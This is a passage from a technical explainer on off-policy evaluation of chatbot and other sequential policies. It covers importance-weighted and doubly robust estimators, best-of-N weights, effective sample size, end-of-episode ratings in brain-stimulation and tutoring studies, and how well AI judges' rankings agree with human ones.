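Bhargava and colleagues first tried their estimators on synthetic problems with seven possible replies to each question. They ran each test 50 times, with new preferences and five new policies each time. The policies were random variations on the logging policy. Each run usually used 3,000 stored rankings of two replies.

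With a correct reward model, the doubly robust estimator with set weights had the smallest absolute error, and the one with ordered-list weights came second. Plain importance weighting did worst when people ranked all seven replies, which have 5,040 possible orders. When the researchers added noise to the reward model's features, the direct method became worse than the weighted estimators, and the doubly robust ones were less affected.

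They also counted how many of the ten pairs of policies each estimator put in the wrong order. An error shared by all five estimated values does not affect this count. By this measure, the direct method was among the best as long as its reward model was correct, and the doubly robust estimator with set weights was among the best throughout.

Their 500-prompt test with real language models used a dataset called Nectar, with seven replies to each prompt. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, served as the logging policy. The target policies were blends of Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3:

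π_α(y) = (1 − α) π_Phi(y) + α π_Llama(y)

At α = 0 the target policy is the logging policy, and at α = 1 it is Llama 3, so estimation gets harder as α rises. When people ranked more than two replies, importance weighting with sets had the smallest absolute error, followed by the two doubly robust estimators, which were almost identical. Importance weighting over ordered lists was worst for every list length. The direct method did well with two replies, but always guessing 0.5 also did well in that case.

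In the Nectar test, Phi-3 and Llama 3 could only choose from seven prewritten replies. The researchers computed the probability of each reply under each model, then rescaled each model's seven probabilities to add up to 1. The result may be encouraging for a company whose assistant picks from prewritten answers, but it provides little evidence about assistants that write free text.

### Best-of-N policies

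A best-of-N policy is a candidate that writes free text and still has manageable weights. It has the incumbent write N replies, scores them with a reward model or an AI judge, and sends the customer the highest-scoring one. It needs no training, but someone has to choose N.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* shows that the weight of a reply depends only on how its score ranks among the incumbent's replies to the same question. Let F be the probability that a fresh reply from the incumbent scores lower. One of the N draws has to produce the reply, and the other N − 1 all have to score lower, so if ties are negligible

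w(y) = N × F^(N−1)

With N = 8, the weight is 8 for a reply that beats all others, 3.8 for one at the 90th percentile and 0.06 for a median one. It never exceeds N, however long the reply. The engineers can estimate F by sampling more replies from the incumbent and scoring them, without knowing any reply's probability. The method therefore suits a model that the company can reach only through another firm's interface. If the outcome is 1 when a stored reply won its comparison and 0 when it lost, the doubly robust estimate is a win rate against the incumbent.

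The paper's tests measured correct answers to school mathematics problems instead of votes. They used three small models, two reward models (OASST and Skywork) and 512 stored answers to each problem. In each run, the estimators saw whether one answer per problem was right, for 3,973 problems, and had to choose N from powers of 2 up to 256. Three of the six combinations show the range of results, as percentage points of accuracy gained over N = 1:

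| Model and scorer | Always N = 256 | N with best direct estimate | N with best doubly robust estimate | Cautious doubly robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Skywork | 23.7 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Skywork | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, OASST | −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

The cautious rule computes a lower confidence limit for each N's improvement over the incumbent, adjusted for comparing several values of N at once. It picks the N with the highest limit, or keeps the incumbent if no limit is above zero. In the last row of the table, every larger N made accuracy worse. Picking the N with the best doubly robust estimate led to a harmful choice in 73% of runs, compared with 14% for the cautious rule. However, the cautious rule gains less when a large N does help.

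More surprisingly, choosing the policy with the best direct estimate beat choosing the one with the best doubly robust estimate in all six combinations. The direct estimates were biased but varied less. At N = 256, they had the smallest typical error in every combination, ranging from 1.3 to 9.7 points, compared with 4.0 to 10.2 for the doubly robust estimates and 15.6 to 19.8 for importance weighting alone. Accuracy alone therefore can't justify preferring doubly robust estimates.

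A better argument for doubly robust estimators is that they can still work when the direct method's model is badly wrong. In a synthetic test, the model greatly overrated some rare, poor replies. The direct method then chose a harmful N in all 300 runs and lost 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The doubly robust estimator never chose a harmful N and gained 0.069 out of a possible 0.071. A developer seldom knows in advance whether the model is badly wrong.

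### Why long outputs break the weights

For candidates not built from the incumbent in this way, the weight must be computed from the probability of the text itself. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so the weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Suppose the candidate is 2% more likely than the incumbent to write each token of some reply. Over 500 tokens, the weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, so that single vote would outweigh thousands of others. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), which deals with the same product in training, notes that the product scales exponentially with length.

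Real token ratios fall on both sides of 1, which doesn't rescue the method. The usual way to measure the damage is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

which is roughly the number of equally weighted votes that would give an equally precise average. If 999 votes have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 500, the effective sample size is 4. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 61% of the votes for replies of 50 tokens and 0.7% for replies of 500.

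*VESPO* (2026), another paper on training, points out that using the geometric mean of the token ratios to remove the effect of length introduces a bias that depends on length. If every token has a ratio of 1.02, a 50-token reply should have a weight of 2.7 and a 500-token reply about 20,000, but the geometric mean gives both 1.02.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) measured the problem on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The four target policies were the same model and prompt run again, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful assistant. They used GPT-5 in place of human raters.

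| Target policy | Effective sample size | After smoothing the weights | Stored replies typical of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful assistant | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

For the last three policies, nearly 5,000 judgments gave an effective sample size of between 20 and 35. Changing the system prompt reduced it as much as changing the model did. It was too low even in the first row, where a policy is compared with itself and should have weights of exactly 1 and an effective sample size of 100%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the recalculated probabilities were unreliable, perhaps because the text was split into tokens differently or the interface did not always return the same numbers.

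Importance weighting ordered 38% of policy pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but raised the share of correct pairs only to 47%. An effective sample size that high means the weights are nearly equal, and with equal weights every candidate gets the incumbent's average score. The direct method ordered 94% of pairs correctly. It used fresh replies from each policy and a cheap AI judge calibrated against some of GPT-5's scores. Adding the importance-weighted correction did not improve the result.

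### Checking the weights before trusting them

A low effective sample size is a good reason to stop, but a high one isn't enough reason to continue, especially after smoothing. The engineers should also check what share of the total weight the largest single weight makes up. If one vote carries a tenth of the total, that customer's mood can move the estimate by several points.

The average weight also needs checking before anyone rescales it. Suppose a candidate behaves like the incumbent 80% of the time and otherwise offers to phone the customer, which the incumbent never does. Every stored reply then has a weight of 0.8, so the effective sample size is 100% and no weight stands out, yet the votes contain no information about these offers. Importance weighting would count every offer as a loss, and the doubly robust estimator would have to rely on the preference model's predictions for them.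 The average weight is 0.8 instead of 1 because a fifth of the candidate's behaviour is missing from the data.

With long replies, the average can also come out close to zero, because most weights are tiny and the few enormous ones belong to replies the incumbent happened not to write. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) show in *OTROPE* that the doubly robust correction then nearly vanishes, so the estimate keeps the direct method's errors. Occasionally the incumbent does write a reply with a huge weight, and the estimate shifts sharply.

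Landesberg and Narayan suggest a more direct test of coverage, which produced the last column of their results above. A stored reply counts as typical of the candidate if its average log-probability per token under the candidate is at least as high as the 10th percentile for the candidate's own replies. If fewer than 70% of the stored replies are typical, they advise against relying on stored data. They set that threshold for detecting differences of about 2 points with about 5,000 prompts, so a company that only cares about larger differences could relax it somewhat. For the three changed policies, they calculate that poor coverage inflates standard errors by a factor of 24 to 61. With 5,000 votes, even a factor of 24 would raise the standard error of a win rate near 50% from 0.7 points to 17.

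It also helps to run the procedure with the incumbent as the candidate. The weights should all be 1 and the win rate 50%. If they aren't, the recorded probabilities are wrong, and estimates for real candidates deserve little trust.

### Weighting by similarity of meaning

Two policies may almost never write the same 500 tokens and still say much the same thing. Xiang and colleagues therefore compare replies by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They choose weights for the stored comparisons that make them resemble the candidate's comparisons as closely as possible, by minimising the total distance between the two sets of embeddings. The estimate keeps the doubly robust form:

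V = mean prediction on the candidate's replies + Σ wᵢ × (vote i − prediction for i)

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the correction can't grow without bound, and nobody needs to know the probability of a reply.

They tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating a model's win rate against a pool of opponents from votes on other models. A majority vote among several small language models supplied the predictions. Because the reply probabilities were unavailable, a classifier estimated the ordinary importance weights. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

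| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust with importance weights | 13.0 | 9.3 |
| Doubly robust with similarity weights | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 15.3 | 22.8 |

An error of 3 points would be small enough to separate A from B in the billing example, where their win rates are 9 points apart. But the error depends on how the method measures similarity. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with word counts, the error for GPT-4 rose to 11.4 points, slightly higher than that of the ordinary doubly robust estimate in the same test. The researchers also assume that the predictions are about equally wrong for replies with similar embeddings, which is risky for bills because "you owe $19" and "you owe $91" are nearly the same sentence.

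### Which candidates the method suits

Importance weighting and its doubly robust version suit candidates that stay close to the incumbent and give short answers. If the assistant chooses among prewritten answers or routes a question to a department, every option has a sizeable probability, so the weights stay moderate. The methods also suit best-of-N policies when N is small. With no ties, the effective sample size for these policies is (2N − 1)/N² of the votes, which is 23% at N = 8 and 0.8% at N = 256. For the 3,973 mathematics problems at N = 256, the formula gives an effective sample size of 31, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* reports about 25.

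The weights are unlikely to work for the company's candidates if they write full paragraphs. A is a different model, so its weights would almost certainly be useless. C and D learned to add links, which the incumbent rarely included, so the company has few votes on replies with links. B is the best prospect, but changing the system prompt was enough to ruin the weights in Landesberg and Narayan's test, and 1,000 steps of training may well change a model more than that. The engineers could compute B's effective sample size in an afternoon, and would probably abandon the weights after seeing it.

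If two candidates pass the checks, the engineers should estimate the difference between them directly, by subtracting one candidate's contribution from the other's for each vote. Both estimates use the same votes, so much of the noise cancels. The engineers should also save each reply's probability when the incumbent writes it, rather than reconstruct it later.

Off-policy evaluation is most valuable where trying out a policy is dangerous or expensive, as with a treatment plan. A chatbot, however, can answer old questions without customers seeing the replies, and the expensive part is judging them. For long answers, it is therefore usually better to generate new replies from each candidate and spend a small budget on judging those. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 trusted labels per candidate to check whether an AI judge calibrated on the incumbent's replies is still accurate on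 the candidate's. Weighting is even less suitable for conversations with several turns, because the weights multiply from one turn to the next.

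## Evaluating multi-step policies from ratings given at the end

A customer with a billing problem may exchange a dozen messages with an AI assistant before rating the conversation from 1 to 10. The company would like to use thousands of these ratings to estimate how customers would rate a new assistant. But each rating covers a whole conversation, so the company can't tell which replies influenced it. The problem is harder for medical devices, which may adjust a treatment hundreds of times before the patient reports how it went.

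### Why one final rating is hard to learn from

As with the tokens of a reply, an episode's importance weight is the product of one probability ratio per step. For example, suppose tutoring software offers one of three kinds of help on each of 12 problems. The old policy picked at random, and the new one makes its most likely choice 60% of the time. Each step in the old data that matches that choice multiplies the weight by 0.6/0.333 = 1.8. An episode that matches on all 12 problems gets a weight of 1.8¹², or about 1,157.

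Ratings after each step would reduce the problem. What the software does on problem 10 can't affect a rating of problem 2, so that rating needs only the ratios from the first two problems. If rₜ is the rating of step t, wₜ is the ratio at step t, and G is a single rating for all T steps, the two estimates are

V_steps = mean of Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (w₁ × … × wₜ) rₜ

V_end = mean of (w₁ × … × w_T) G

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao et al., 2023) proves that V_steps has no more variance than V_end if the step ratings are not negative on average and the weights are positively correlated with the weighted ratings.

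Methods that don't use these weights also have problems. Fitted Q-evaluation, for example, estimates the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the predicted value of what follows. If the only reward comes at step 300, the estimate for step 299 depends on the one for step 300, and so on back to the start, with some error added at each step. Discounting makes the rewards even more uneven. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward at step 300 has to be about 20 times the rating for the discounted total to equal the rating, while the other 299 rewards are zero.

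### Spreading the rating back over the steps

Gao and colleagues first estimate how much each step contributed to the final rating, then run an ordinary estimator on those contributions. Suppose two conversations begin with the same two exchanges and differ only in the third, and customers rate them 9 and 3. Taken alone, the 9 could be 3 + 3 + 3 or 0 + 0 + 9. But if an exchange contributes the same amount in both conversations, the third exchanges must account for the 6-point difference.

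Real episodes rarely share identical steps, so the method relies on similarity. One neural network learns to turn each moment of an episode into a short list of numbers that keeps the information needed to reconstruct the situation, the programmed reward and the final rating. Moments with similar lists count as neighbours. A second network then reads the whole episode and assigns a reward r̂ₜ to each step, by maximising

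mean over episodes of [ log P(Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ r̂ₜ = G) − C × Σₜ Lₜ ]

The first term is high when the discounted rewards add up to the rating. The penalty Lₜ grows as a step's reward moves away from (1 − γ)G′, where G′ is the rating of an episode that contains one of that step's neighbours. A reward of (1 − γ)G′ at every step of an endless episode would add up to G′ after discounting. Over a short episode, it adds up to less. With γ = 0.99 and 12 steps, the total is only 11% of G′. The two terms then favour different rewards, and the constant C sets how much weight the penalty gets.

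The method assumes that people value similar situations similarly, but their feedback isn't always consistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected feedback from 50 people during three computer games. For each of eight stretches of play per game, the researchers found the most similar stretch at least 100 time steps away. People often gave very different feedback to nearly identical play. Slow reactions could explain some of this, and a considered rating at the end may be more consistent, but the assumption needs testing in each application.

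### Brain stimulation

Gao and colleagues tested the method on four people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in their brains. Every two seconds, a policy used the patient's recent brain signals to set the strength of the electrical stimulation. The programmed reward subtracted 0.2 times the strength, to save battery. It subtracted another 1 whenever beta power, a brain signal that the disease can raise, was above a threshold. Each session lasted at least 300 steps, or ten minutes.

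The patient's satisfaction rating, from 1 to 10, made up 50% of the "human return", and hand-grasp speed and tremor made up 25% each.

Each patient had six policies to compare: five trained ones, and one that always used the lowest permitted strength. More than 100 minutes of clinical testing per policy supplied the true human returns. The table shows how well programmed and human returns agreed, and how far below the best human return a clinic would have ended up by choosing on programmed return:

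| Patient | Rank correlation | Loss with highest programmed return | Loss with second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| #0 | −0.2 | 3% | 44% |
| #1 | −0.6 | 5% | 22% |
| #2 | 0.09 | 1% | 58% |
| #3 | 0.09 | 0% | 57% |

The programmed return ranked the policies very poorly but still put a good one first, apparently by luck. For every patient, the policy with the second-highest programmed return had the lowest human return of the six. For patient #2, the top two programmed returns were −79.18 and −80.63, so a 2% error could have turned a 1% loss into a 58% loss.

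The linear (Pearson) correlations were also negative for all four patients, from −0.28 to −0.60, so policies with higher programmed returns tended to have lower human returns. Gao and colleagues attribute the negative signs to programmed rewards being penalties while human returns are positive numbers. That can't be the reason, because adding a constant to every return leaves a correlation unchanged.

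Spreading the ratings back over earlier steps made the estimators much more accurate. When the whole rating stayed on the last step, the rank correlation with the true human returns, averaged over the four patients, was 0.50 to 0.56, depending on the estimator. With the new method, it rose to 0.69 to 0.76, and the average error fell by more than half for every estimator.

The choice of policy hardly improved. Top-choice regret, measured here as a share of the best policy's return, averaged 4% to 5.5% with or without the new method. Clinicians had already screened out policies that might harm patients or work poorly, so several of those left had similar returns. Choosing by the programmed return measured in the clinic would have given an average regret of only 2%, but that isn't a fair comparison because the estimators had to work from other controllers' data.

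### Tutoring

The second field study used a tutoring system in a probability course at North Carolina State University, with 1,288 students over five academic years. On each of 12 problems, the software told the student to work alone, offered hints, or showed the full solution. The programmed reward was 1 if the student's answer was at least 80% correct, and 0 if the answer fell below that or the software had shown the solution.

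The human return was entirely an exam result:

G = (score after − score before) / √(1 − score before)

A student who improves from 36% to 60% gets 0.24/0.8 = 0.30, as does one who improves from 75% to 90%. In the final year, the rank correlation between students' programmed and human returns was only 0.10. The programmed reward gave no extra credit for solving a problem without hints.

The estimators used data from the first four years (1,148 students) to rank four policies that the university deployed in the fifth (140 students). Three were trained policies and the fourth chose at random. Each cell gives the rank correlation, with top-choice regret in brackets:

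| Estimator | Programmed rewards, remainder at the end | Whole rating at the end | Rating spread back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.47 (0.36) | 0.40 (0.36) | 0.80 (0.41) |
| Doubly robust | 0.33 (0.41) | 0.40 (0.41) | 0.53 (0.41) |
| DICE | 0.47 (0.55) | 0.33 (0.45) | 0.53 (0.37) |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.27 (0.36) | 0.40 (0.41) | 0.47 (0.41) |

(DICE estimates how often the new policy would reach each situation and take each action, relative to the old data, so it avoids multiplying weights over steps.)

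With importance weighting, the rank correlation roughly doubled, but the choice of policy got slightly worse. As in the earlier example of the billing company's candidates, an estimate that swaps only the top two of four policies has a correlation of 0.8 and still picks the wrong one. The table's figures are averages over three runs, so they don't correspond to any single ordering, but the average correlation can also rise while the average choice gets worse.

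Four policies are too few to show much. They have 24 possible orders, and 4 of those have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the true one, so a random ranking would do that well one time in six. It would reach 0.4 or more in 9 of the 24. The three runs used different random seeds for the algorithm, so they don't show how the results would vary with other students or policies.

The "true" order is also uncertain. If the 140 students were split evenly, each policy had 35, and the difference between two policies' average gains would have a standard error of about 0.24 standard deviations of an individual student's gain. Two policies would have to differ by nearly half a standard deviation before anyone could order them with much confidence.

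The study also does not show whether the method can predict students' opinions, because they never rated the tutor. A student may prefer software that shows the solution but learn less from it.

No independent replication of either field study seems to exist. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest successor, by an overlapping team working on the same tutoring system, also with 1,288 students. They grouped students by their characteristics at the start and chose a policy for each group. One group had only 45 students, so they added artificial episodes generated by a model. They report that learning outcomes improved by 208% compared with selection rules written by instructors, and by 136% compared with existing selection methods. A small improvement can be a large percentage when the original gain is small, so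 these figures alone don't show how much more the students learned. But the approach is sensible, because a single ranking will pick the wrong policy for some students if different students do best with different policies.

### Learning from policies that people have already rated

A company that has deployed many versions of its assistant could rank new ones without working out which step led to each rating. It knows the average rating of each old version, so it can train a model to recognise how highly rated versions behave. Jin and colleagues call this supervised off-policy ranking.

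The model describes a policy by the actions it would take in a large sample of stored situations. It groups similar situations, summarises the policy's actions in each group, and combines the summaries into one score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula on each pair of old policies to adjust the scores so that better policies get higher ones. The method needs only the ranking of the old policies, not rewards from individual steps.

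Jin and colleagues tested the model on 12 tasks (three simulated robots with four datasets each), training it on 30 policies saved during one training run. On ten other policies from the same run, it had the best rank correlation of five methods on 10 tasks and the best regret for a top-three shortlist on all 12. On policies from three different training algorithms, which behaved much less like the ones it had learned from, it came first on only 5 tasks for rank correlation and 6 for regret.

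The billing company's policies B, C and D come from one training run, so earlier checkpoints of that run would make good training examples. But customers would have to rate dozens of them first, and so far they have rated only the incumbent. The method better suits a firm that releases a new version every week.

### How much data the theory requires

Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a statistical guarantee for a two-stage method. It learns a reward for each step from preference labels, and then applies fitted Q-evaluation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected error is at most

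H × [ κ₁ × (K^(−α/(2α+d)) + √(D/K)) + (κ₁ + κ₂) × M^(−β/(2β+2m)) ]

H is the number of steps, each with K recorded moves and M preference labels. D is the number of measurements that describe a situation and action, and d is the number of dimensions in which they vary, which is usually smaller. Preferences depend on m underlying features. The exponents α and β measure how smoothly values and rewards change.

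The coverage term κ₁ compares the new policy's behaviour with the recorded moves, and κ₂ compares it with the labelled examples. Both equal H if coverage is perfect, and grow as the new policy spends more time in situations that the data rarely include. Because the last term adds them, poor coverage in the labels doesn't multiply the effect of poor coverage in the moves. The number of labels needed can still be large. If m and β are both 2, the label term shrinks with the fourth root of M, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

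The guarantee doesn't apply to the billing company's ratings. It assumes that people compare individual steps, that their choices follow an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, and that they can also choose a fixed reference option worth zero. It also assumes that the values computed at each stage of fitted Q-evaluation are smooth. Li and colleagues report no experiments.

A result for whole-episode ratings comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They choose the step rewards whose totals best fit the ratings, by least squares. If the total lies between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ the error this causes in a policy's value is at most a constant times

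H^(3/2) × √( S × log(N/δ) / n )

for n rated episodes and N possible reward functions, one of which must be correct. S is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of the new policy's chance of being in that situation and taking that action to the old policy's. In the tutoring example at the start of this section, S would be 1.8 if the kind of help didn't affect the situations that followed, compared with 1,157 for whole episodes.

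Jia and colleagues show why large errors in the step rewards can't often cancel out and go unnoticed in the totals. Many episodes pass through any common situation, and what happens after it doesn't depend on how the episode got there. If errors before that point varied a lot, later errors couldn't consistently cancel them, and the totals would fit the ratings badly.

That argument requires episodes to share situations, as they might if a brain-stimulation policy uses only the last ten readings. It doesn't hold for a chatbot whose situation is the entire conversation so far, because two long conversations are almost never the same. Jia and colleagues note that, for language models, S is then essentially as large as the ratio for whole episodes. Their bound also excludes the error of the ordinary estimator the company would run afterwards.

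Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how many episodes are needed to find a good policy when each episode gets only one rating. For episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, getting within ε of the best policy can require on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is H³/ε². The extra factor of H would be 12 for the tutor and at least 300 for the brain stimulator, though these are worst cases and ignore constants. Preferences between whole episodes give the same dependence on H, but require additional episodes depending on how noisy the preferences are.

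All these results assume that the total is a sum of step rewards. Customers may not rate that way, since a single wrong amount can spoil an otherwise excellent conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) allows the rating to depend on the whole episode, but its method requires a known list of features for each episode.

Ren and Xie show that without such structure, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose an episode succeeds only if every step is right, as with a combination lock. If the old policy picks one of two options at random at each of H steps, it succeeds on average once in 2^H attempts, and a failure doesn't reveal which step was wrong. Any method may then need on the order of 2^H episodes, even though the old policy tried each option half the time at every step. That is 4,096 episodes for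 12 steps, and far too many to collect for 300. The billing company could avoid the problem by having an accountant mark the first wrong reply in a sample of failed conversations.

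## Choosing checkpoints with reward models and AI judges

If the billing company's training run had saved 30 checkpoints instead of three, comparing each with the incumbent on 200 human votes would take 6,000 votes. At the price of usable crowd labels quoted earlier, that would cost about $5,600 for each training run. Developers therefore usually have a model score the checkpoints and collect human votes only for the few that score best.

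### Three ways to score a checkpoint

One option is to have each checkpoint answer the same n questions and average the scores that a reward model r̂ gives the replies:

score(π) = (1/n) Σ r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Ranking checkpoints with a reward model assumes that the model is about equally accurate on every checkpoint's replies. This becomes less likely as training goes on, because the reward model was usually trained on labeled replies from older policies.

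Measuring accuracy on held-out preference pairs takes even less compute, because the checkpoints don't have to write anything. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) used a version of this measure to select checkpoints. It chose the checkpoint with the largest share of pairs for which training had raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, after adjusting for length. A pair can count as a success even if the checkpoint still gives the rejected reply the higher probability. As described earlier, a policy can also order the stored replies perfectly while mostly writing something worse.

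The third option is the win rate under an AI judge, which compares each checkpoint's replies with an anchor's. The judge should see each pair in both orders. Han and Kim (2026) found in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* that reversing the order changed the verdicts of five judges in 11% to 22% of comparisons, and they usually counted such a conflict as a tie. With 500 questions and both orders, comparing 30 checkpoints with one anchor takes 30,000 verdicts, while comparing every pair of checkpoints takes 435,000. The win rate is only useful if the judge's errors don't favour some checkpoints over others.

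### Ranking systems and picking replies

An AI judge can rank whole systems, or it can pick the best of several replies to one question, as in a best-of-N policy. Developers often test judges for both jobs by correlating their scores with trusted scores over a large set of replies. These invented scores show what can go wrong:

| Reply | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, system A | 90 | 80 |
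| Easy question, system B | 80 | 85 |
| Hard question, system A | 40 | 30 |
| Hard question, system B | 30 | 35 |

The correlation is 0.96 because the judge correctly scores both replies to the hard question below both replies to the easy one. But it picks the worse reply on each question. It also ranks B above A, by 60 to 55, when A is better by 65 to 55.

The engineers need to know how well the judge orders replies to the same question if they use it to pick replies. If they use it to rank systems, they need to know whether its average scores put the systems in the order people would. A judge can be bad at picking replies and still rank systems well if its errors vary at random from question to question, because random errors average out.

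In March 2026, Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how large the gap can be. GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and Landesberg compared its scores with quality scores already stored with the replies. He measured the share of the possible improvement that the judge captured:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best replies − quality of random picks)

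The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 over all replies, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 within a prompt. Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge chose the best reply 31.6% of the time. Most of the variation in both sets of scores (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference) was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among replies to the same prompt. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied.

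Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, recovered between 18.6% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 69.4% (GPT-5.2), and each had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. The reference scores are a stand-in for quality, so these figures don't directly measure how often people would have liked the judges' choices.

Comparing replies directly helped when there were only two. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. But with four replies and a strict budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each reply separately.

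The choice of test cases matters as much. When Landesberg added replies from a deliberately unhelpful assistant, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the good replies apart. A company choosing among several decent checkpoints should test its judge on checkpoints of similar quality.

### How closely judges' rankings match people's

Han and Kim directly tested how well AI judges' rankings of systems match the human ranking. They took 4,000 comparisons between nine systems from Chatbot Arena, where one user had voted on each comparison, and had five AI judges compare the same replies. One of their preregistered hypotheses was that the median Kendall correlation between the judges' rankings and the human ranking would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

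| Judge | Agreement on single votes (κ) | Rank correlation | Correct among clear conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

Cohen's κ is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. The human votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 pairs of systems. The last column gives the number of those pairs for which the judge's verdicts also showed a statistically significant winner.

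The top two judges agreed only modestly with individual voters, yet reversed just two of the 36 possible pairs in the ranking. Random disagreement would produce this pattern. If a judge reversed 30% of people's votes at random, A's win rate against the incumbent would fall from 71% to 58% and B's from 62% to 55%. A would still lead, but by 3.6 points instead of 9, so telling A and B apart would take about six times as many verdicts.

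Collecting more verdicts from an AI judge doesn't help if its taste differs systematically from people's. For 22 of 23 pairs with a clear human preference, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to reliably identify the one people preferred. Eight of those pairs needed at least 50 human votes, so these judges were less noisy than individual people. But Luna failed to reliably identify the one people preferred on 16 of the pairs, even with the largest samples tested.

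Sonnet and Opus are larger models than Haiku and may have penalised mistakes that users missed, so a judge that agrees more with users isn't necessarily more accurate. With nine systems, the gap between 0.67 and 0.89 is also a difference of only four pairs.

Developers without human labels often check a result by repeating it with a second judge. Haiku and Luna agreed on a clear winner in only eight of 23 pairs. They were right on seven of those eight, which is much more accurate than Luna alone, but Haiku alone was right on 22 of the 23. Checking Haiku against Flash-Lite caught no errors, because each made only one mistake, on the same pair.

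Agreement was lower in the study of anchors by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 18 of the 22 anchors gave a Kendall correlation with the human ranking between 0.43 and 0.54. The average of 0.48 means the two rankings agree on about 74% of pairs. Dropping the anchor and comparing all 231 pairs of models raised the correlation only to 0.495, and none of the five judges exceeded 0.514 with this method. Choosing a better anchor can't make a judge's preferences match people's. Part of the disagreement may come from the prompts, though, because the human ranking used Chatbot Arena's overall scores, while the judges compared answers to a benchmark's difficult questions and creative writing tasks.

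The subject matters too. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared AI judges with human panels on marketing ideas, Spearman correlations were typically 0.35 or lower. On the 1,994 items in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), by contrast, 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings. People also agreed closely with each other on those items, with an average κ of 0.80. A judge has a better chance of matching people where people have a shared idea of what is good. (High agreement on items still doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of systems.)

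### Weighting judges and correcting them

A company with several judges can give more weight to those that discriminate better. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a sensitivity γ for each judge k to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The method estimates each system's score s and each judge's sensitivity γ together, without human labels. If A's score is 0.41 above B's, a judge with γ = 2 would prefer A 69% of the time, and one with γ = 0.5 would prefer A 55% of the time. One verdict from the first judge would carry roughly as much information about the score gap as 14 from the second.

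In simulations where judges differed in this way, the ordinary model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as the data grew, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates. The weighted model's intervals continued to contain the true scores close to 95% of the time. The researchers also report that the weighted model agreed better with human preferences on several public benchmarks.

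But γ measures how consistently a judge follows the ranking the judges jointly support. If most of them favor long answers, the method gives extra weight to the judge that favors them most consistently. The method would probably discount Luna in a group with the other four judges above, but it could discount Haiku in a group of judges like Luna.

Human labels can correct a bias that the judges share. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that a judge's underlying score equals β times the human one plus an adjustment for features such as length:

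Z_judge = β Z_human + γ · X

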